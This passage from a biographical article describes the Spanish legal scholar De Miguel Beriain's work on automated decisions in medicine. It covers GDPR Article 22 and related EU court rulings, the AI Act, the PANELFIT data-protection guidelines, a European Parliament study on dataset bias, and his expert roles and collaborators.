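He worried about medical decisions that become automatic without anyone having chosen to automate them. His 2019 article in the Spanish ethics journal *Dilemata*, *Medicina personalizada, algoritmos predictivos y utilización de sistemas de decisión automatizados*, discusses the ethical problems of predictive algorithms in personalised medicine and proposes some solutions. It was part of a debate on robotics and assistive technology. The material was probably a year older, because a report on the website of CGCOM, the council of Spain's medical associations, has a chapter with almost the same title. That report may well be the 166-page one on precision medicine that he wrote with Romeo Casabona and Nicolás Jiménez for the Roche Institute foundation in 2018.

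One remedy he supported was a new profession, the health information counselor, which others had proposed in the journal *Academic Medicine*. *Data Driven Medicine Needs a New Profession* (2018), a post on the blog of the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's health law centre, summarises the proposal. Many people had called for doctors to learn more genomics and data science. According to the post, this is unfair and unfeasible because doctors are already overworked and few have time in an ordinary appointment to interpret such varied data. Counselors with broad training would instead help both doctors and patients interpret it.

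In a one-page letter to the same journal, *Health Information Counselors Help Avoid Automatized Decisions in Health Care*, De Miguel Beriain (2019) argued that the counselors would also help keep software from making medical decisions. A doctor who lacks the time and training to question a prediction will tend to follow it, so the software in effect makes the decision. His CV lists the letter under a bolder title, in which counselors "might be essential".

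He made the case at greater length in a co-authored article, *Machine learning in the EU health care context* (2020), which says the doctor-patient relationship has become a "physician-computer-patient relationship". He and his co-authors thought at the time that the promised gains in cost and quality had not yet appeared in clinical practice, but that the relationship was changing anyway. They argue that the traditional principles of medical law cannot cope with this change. They call the GDPR right not to be subject to purely automated decisions "adequate but not sufficient", and ask for further regulation and counselors.

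A counselor would have more time than a doctor, but could not explain a model's prediction if nobody knows why the model made it. Doctors might then come to defer to the counselor as they had to the machine. Somebody would also have to pay for the new profession. The proposal works best where the information exists but doctors cannot keep up with it, as with genetic test results or a model's known error rates.

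### Article 22 and the human reviewer

The 2020 article discusses the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data. Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, so a Spanish defendant in Loomis's position would not rely on Article 22 itself.

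When De Miguel was writing, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibited such decisions or only let people object to them, and about what counted as "solely" automated. For example, if a bank clerk reads a computer's score and then signs a loan refusal, the clerk may have made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with both questions on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a lender had refused her a loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a 2026 article, explains that the ruling also settled the older dispute by treating Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, subject to the exceptions. The article compares the ruling with decisions by national courts and data protection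 authorities, and concludes that human review fails when it amounts to rubber-stamping, as it does when reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

The ruling makes Article 22 stronger than it looked in 2020. If a hospital's software scores patients and the doctors nearly always follow the score, the score might now count as the decision, and the hospital could not avoid the rule by having a doctor sign off. But the ruling does not give doctors the time or knowledge to disagree with the score, which was the part of the problem that counselors were supposed to solve.

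Human reviewers are a real safeguard only if they catch the computer's mistakes. De Miguel and Pérez Estrada quote the Spanish lawyer Elena Gil González, who reports that some companies have employees check their computers' recommendations but that the employees rarely reject one. This suggests that the safeguard is weak, but it could also mean that the computers are usually right. De Miguel and Pérez Estrada do not say how many of the wrong recommendations the employees catch.

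The judge in the Loomis case had full authority to ignore the score, and knew about the crime and the defendant's record from other sources, but he had no way to tell whether the score was good. A doctor who has examined the patient is somewhat better placed, because the examination may contradict the prediction. So human review can protect people only where the reviewer has independent knowledge of the case, some understanding of the tool, and the power to overrule it, which is the condition the law can most easily guarantee.

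In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. This is close to what De Miguel wanted for Loomis, though it does not require the tool to be open source.

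### The AI Act and legal personhood

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in criminal justice and medicine. In 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, De Miguel published a chapter on its possible impact on automated systems in criminal law. His publications listed on science.eus also include a 2022 chapter with six pieces of advice for health organisations that develop AI, and a 2023 article on bias in biomedical AI.

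His 2019 article with Pérez Estrada offers a standard for judging the Act. They argued that a model's reliability often depends on the quality of the data used to build it, and endorsed the European Parliament's call for regular checks that the data are representative. They accepted that some bias will always remain. They also wanted lawmakers to decide how to audit these systems before courts use any of them, though they admitted that opaque models are difficult to audit.

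The Act meets some of De Miguel and Pérez Estrada's demands, since it requires representative training data and human oversight for high-risk systems. Its requirements for independent validation are weaker than the ones they proposed, because it lets the developers of most criminal justice systems assess their own compliance. The argument for self-assessment is that outside audits are slow and expensive, and that there may not be enough qualified auditors. De Miguel and Pérez Estrada would have reason to be dissatisfied with self-assessment, since they objected to COMPAS partly because nobody independent had tested it.

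These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those in criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

He has no known text on legal personhood for AI, meaning the ability to hold rights and duties in law. None of the titles on his CV or on the science.eus list for 2022 to 2024 concerns it, though he may have written or spoken about it in years those lists do not cover. His argument that dignity does not depend on species does not settle the matter, because dignity and legal personhood are different. Companies, for example, have legal personhood, but nobody concludes that they have dignity.

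## European projects, expert roles and collaborators

De Miguel wrote much of his practical advice on AI for PANELFIT, an EU-funded project he helped run from 2018 to 2022. He had twelve years' experience of European research projects by then, nearly all in biology, medicine or public emergencies.

### From chimeras to disasters

One of the first was CHIMBRIDS (2006–2007), led by Jochen Taupitz from Mannheim, which compared how countries regulate research that mixes human and animal cells. For the project's book, De Miguel and Romeo Casabona worked out how Spanish law would treat ten test cases. These included gestating one species in the womb of another and a fertility test that checks whether human sperm can penetrate a hamster's egg.

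SYBHEL (2009–2012), led by Ainsley Newson, dealt with the ethics and law of using synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, in human health. De Miguel organised its workshops on patents and property in Bilbao in 2010 and on patents and regulation in The Hague in 2012. He also edited a 2014 book on the subject with Romeo Casabona, and his own chapter in it is subtitled "In Defence of the Patent System".

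He also wrote the winning bid for a European Commission study, which brought UPV/EHU €32,500. The study compared the 27 member states' laws on preparing for biological threats. The group held a workshop for experts in Brussels on 6 September 2010 and sent the Commission its report nine days later.

The study led to EDEN (2013–2016), a project on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive emergencies, headed by Clive Goodchild of the defence company BAE Systems. De Miguel ran two workshops in Bilbao in 2015, one on the law of such emergencies and one on the ethics. He later wrote a chapter on the EU's solidarity clause, the treaty article that obliges member states to help one another after a terrorist attack or a disaster.

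People outside Bilbao led most of these projects, and De Miguel Beriain's group supplied legal and ethical expertise. The usual method was to compare existing laws, bring specialists together and publish a book. His CV lists funding of €20,610 for CHIMBRIDS, €133,080 for SYBHEL and €168,480 for EDEN, apparently the group's share of each. The group itself led PANELFIT, for which UPV/EHU received about two and a half times the largest sum he lists for any earlier EU project.

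### PANELFIT

PANELFIT stands for Participatory Approaches to a New Ethical and Legal Framework for ICT (information and communication technology). The project aimed to help researchers, companies and officials adapt to new EU rules on data, above all the GDPR. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, small and medium-sized firms might find this especially hard. Romeo Casabona coordinated the project, and De Miguel was deputy coordinator. His main task, according to the project's staff page, was to coordinate and support the team in producing its results. The budget was €2,798,038, of which UPV/EHU received €628,662.50.

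The partners included a law and technology group in Brussels, the data protection centre in Kiel and OBC Transeuropa, an Italian media organisation. ITA, the technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, was mainly responsible for security and cybersecurity. The marine sciences institute of Spain's research council also took part, probably because of its experience with citizen science. It received €87,811, according to ICM-CSIC's *PANELFIT*.

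Published counts of the partners differ. CORDIS lists 14 besides the coordinator, UPV/EHU, but two left early and two were affiliates that had not signed the grant agreement. PANELFIT's *Press kit* (2021) lists 11, which matches the CORDIS list with UPV/EHU included and those four left out. OBC Transeuropa's *PANELFIT* lists 13, probably leaving out only two of the four.

The project began on 1 November 2018 and was due to end on 31 October 2021 but ran until 30 April 2022. Besides the guidelines, it produced a code of conduct for researchers, a handbook for journalists, an information pack for citizens and a critical analysis of the existing rules. The project also included unplanned work on the pandemic. De Miguel and Jon Rueda wrote about immunity passports in 2020 and vaccination certificates in 2021. Also in 2021, De Miguel, writing alone, argued against vaccinating the young to protect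 the old.

The project produced more than forty scientific articles, according to its final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Some have little to do with information technology. The publications listed in CORDIS's *Participatory Approaches to a New Ethical and Legal Framework for ICT* include his criticism of the Geneva Statement on heritable genome editing and his reply to Boardman on disability.

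### Advice for AI developers

De Miguel wrote most of the AI part of *Guidelines on Data Protection Ethical and Legal Issues in ICT Research* (De Miguel Beriain, Schaber and colleagues, 2022). It starts from the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a Commission expert group published in 2019 and examines where they overlap with duties under the GDPR. In *Step by step*, De Miguel arranges the practical advice by the six stages of a typical project: defining the purpose, understanding the data, preparing the data, building the model, evaluating it and putting it to use. He wants developers to check for bias and unexpected effects throughout.

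Much of the advice concerns human review. Developers should plan for it from the design stage and make outputs and screens that reviewers can understand. Reviewers need training, authority and incentives to overrule the system. The organisation should also record every decision, whether the person affected contested it, and whether the result changed. These records would give some evidence of whether reviewers merely approve what the computer recommends. The authors mostly selected and organised these points, which come largely from draft guidance by the British data protection regulator.

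They also warn developers about inferred data. In a 2013 study of more than 58,000 volunteers, researchers used Facebook "likes" to predict personal traits, and their model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases. The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data cover such predictions too.

The guidelines include a worked example, a tool that diagnoses COVID-19 from X-rays. PANELFIT's *Business understanding*, the page on the first stage, asks the developer to decide what the tool is for. It could:

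- support a radiologist;
- help a family doctor decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist;
- replace the doctor and make the diagnosis itself;
- carry out a first triage, recommending whether a family doctor or a specialist should see the patient.

The page treats the last two as automated decision-making, which brings much stricter rules and may be illegal in many countries. A tool that replaces the doctor also has to be extremely accurate. Developers should decide early how accurate the tool must be, because this affects how much patient data the project needs. They should seriously consider a lower but acceptable level of accuracy if it would require considerably less data. If a simple model and an opaque one perform about equally well, they should choose the simple one.

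The developer must then write an assessment of the risks to patients, appoint a data protection officer and check the separate law on medical devices. The programmers may never meet a patient and may not realise how their choices affect patients, so the team should train them in the law and ethics or bring in an expert.

Beginning with the purpose makes sense, since a developer cannot judge how much data is necessary without knowing what the data is for. But the second use is close to the fourth. Since the SCHUFA ruling of 2023, a developer who chose the second use to avoid the stricter rules could still face them if family doctors nearly always followed the tool.

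That ruling and the final AI Act both came after PANELFIT had ended, and the guidelines' home page still describes the Act as a draft. The project meant the guidelines to be editable, but the page carries a warning that they may be out of date. The outside checking was also weaker than planned. PANELFIT originally wanted two data protection agencies to validate the guidelines. In the end, more than 25 reviewers commented on drafts and an outside expert validated the updated texts. Marko Sijan, an adviser at the Croatian data protection authority, validated the AI part. PANELFIT states that reviewers and validators gave personal opinions, not those of their organisations, so a developer who followed the guidelines could not claim that any regulator had approved the advice.

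It is unclear how many developers have used the guidelines. The final report describes a deep impact, but its evidence is mostly about activity: 75 people took part in events and the consultation, about 100 attended the final conferences, and the project ran its online course nine times. The report names no company or research team that applied the guidelines. An online directory of ethics guides lists them as *PANELFIT guidelines for data protection*, which shows that someone outside the project thought them worth recommending, but doesn't show that developers followed them.

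### The European Parliament's study of bias

De Miguel co-wrote *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022), a European Parliamentary Research Service study, with Pilar Nicolás Jiménez, Guillermo Lazcoz Moratinos and four researchers from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose team wrote the technical part. The Parliament's panel on science and technology requested the study, and the authors presented it to the panel on 7 July 2022.

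The authors first distinguish two meanings of bias. In statistics, it means that a system leans consistently in one direction. Users may want this, since a social service, for example, should favour people on low incomes. In ordinary use, bias means unfair prejudice. Developers must sometimes introduce statistical bias to remove unfair prejudice. For example, hiring records may accurately reflect how few women companies have appointed as executives, so a fair hiring tool would need deliberately adjusted data.

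They then identify a gap in EU law. Discrimination law protects people only on certain grounds, such as sex or religion, so a tool that charges country people more than city people for the same product does not violate it. They propose filling this gap with the GDPR's requirement that processing be fair, but acknowledge that nobody has defined "fair" precisely enough and that the GDPR does not cover anonymised data.

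They offer five policy options, although the text announces four:

1. Pass no new law specifically on bias, and resolve conflicts between the GDPR and the newer rules instead.
2. Prevent bias from the first stages of development, with relevant and representative data.
3. Create certificates for databases that describe what the data contain.
4. Give people affected by an AI system the right to information about the databases behind it.
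5. Help companies comply, for instance with subsidies and good public databases.

The third option depends on the observation that nobody can call a dataset fair without knowing its purpose. Data about women alone suit a tool for cervical cancer but not one that allocates hospital beds. A certificate should therefore describe the data rather than approve them. The authors doubt that certificates should be compulsory in general, but consider it unwise to build high-risk tools without them. García Higuera (2022), in *STOA study on auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making*, warns that certificates may create a false sense of safety, because systems and their data keep changing.

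García Higuera, who managed the study for the Parliament, also writes that the legal analysis calls for "additional regulatory tools", which seems to conflict with the first option. He most likely meant the laws already in draft, including the AI Act. The authors thought these laws might be enough, but doubted that letting developers certify their own systems would work.

The study is more optimistic about AI than his article on criminal trials. It argues that rejecting AI because of bias would hide discrimination rather than prevent it, since people are biased too, and that one machine is easier to correct than thousands of recruiters. The machine is easier to correct if someone can find the fault. But if nobody does, it repeats the same bias with every applicant, whereas an applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter may find a fairer one elsewhere.

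### Expert roles

De Miguel has advised both the EU and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with a wider membership. For EU bodies, besides the Parliament study, he has been:

- an evaluator of research projects for the European Commission, from 24 June 2010 to 31 December 2012;
- a member of the expert group on ethics and research integrity in the Science with and for Society programme of Horizon 2020, the EU's research fund, from 20 February 2016 to September 2017.

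His CV also lists him as an expert of the Council of Europe, based on two events. On 1 October 2014 he was an invited expert at a bioethics meeting in Paris. On 25 September 2015 he represented the Council in Vienna at another organisation's round table on human trafficking, where he joined a panel on the Council's convention against trafficking in human organs.

He represented Spain, in a personal capacity, on the management committees of two networks in COST, a European programme that pays for researchers to meet and cooperate. The first, from 2010 to 2014, studied "bio-objects", living things and materials that biotechnology makes hard to classify. The second, planned for April 2016 to April 2020, was on medicine shortages, and he co-led one of its working groups. He also co-wrote, with many others, a 2018 article comparing how 26 countries in Europe and western Asia try to prevent shortages.

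More recently he has joined the 25-member scientific committee of the *Revista de Privacidad, Innovación y Tecnología* (2026), a journal on privacy and technology that the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) first published in April 2026. Other members include the heads of the Basque and Catalan data protection authorities and a Supreme Court judge. The role is academic and gives him no part in the agency's decisions.

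### Collaborators

Pilar Nicolás Jiménez has worked with him mainly on health data, from biobanks and clinical records to the Parliament's study. Guillermo Lazcoz Moratinos first wrote with him for a journal of emergency medicine, in short pieces. In 2018 the two wrote about clinical trials on emergency patients and, with Iker Conal, argued that the law should require health services to take precautions against flu. Lazcoz then wrote the 2020 article on machine learning in health care with De Miguel and Begoña Sanz Echevarría. Sanz, who supervised De Miguel's third doctorate, had already written with him in 2018 about patents on time-lapse monitoring of embryos, a question they argued had nothing to do with human dignity.

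Emilio Armaza has worked with De Miguel on the widest range of subjects. They wrote in 2008 about what the crime of cloning is meant to protect, and later about living wills, mitochondrial transfer, gene editing and the EU's arrangements for responding to crises. Armaza led a Spanish project on bioterrorism from 2015 to 2017, and De Miguel was a member. In 2019, De Miguel and Dónal O'Mathúna edited a book on the ethics and law of the kinds of emergency that EDEN had studied.

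His work with the Italian jurist Simone Penasa has mostly compared European rules, including those on biobanks and the bodies that supervise clinical trials. In 2017 the two published a critical analysis of a Council of Europe recommendation on research with human biological materials, using experts' comments from its public consultation. The next year they asked whether choosing embryos by their chance of survival was a moral obligation or a form of eugenics.
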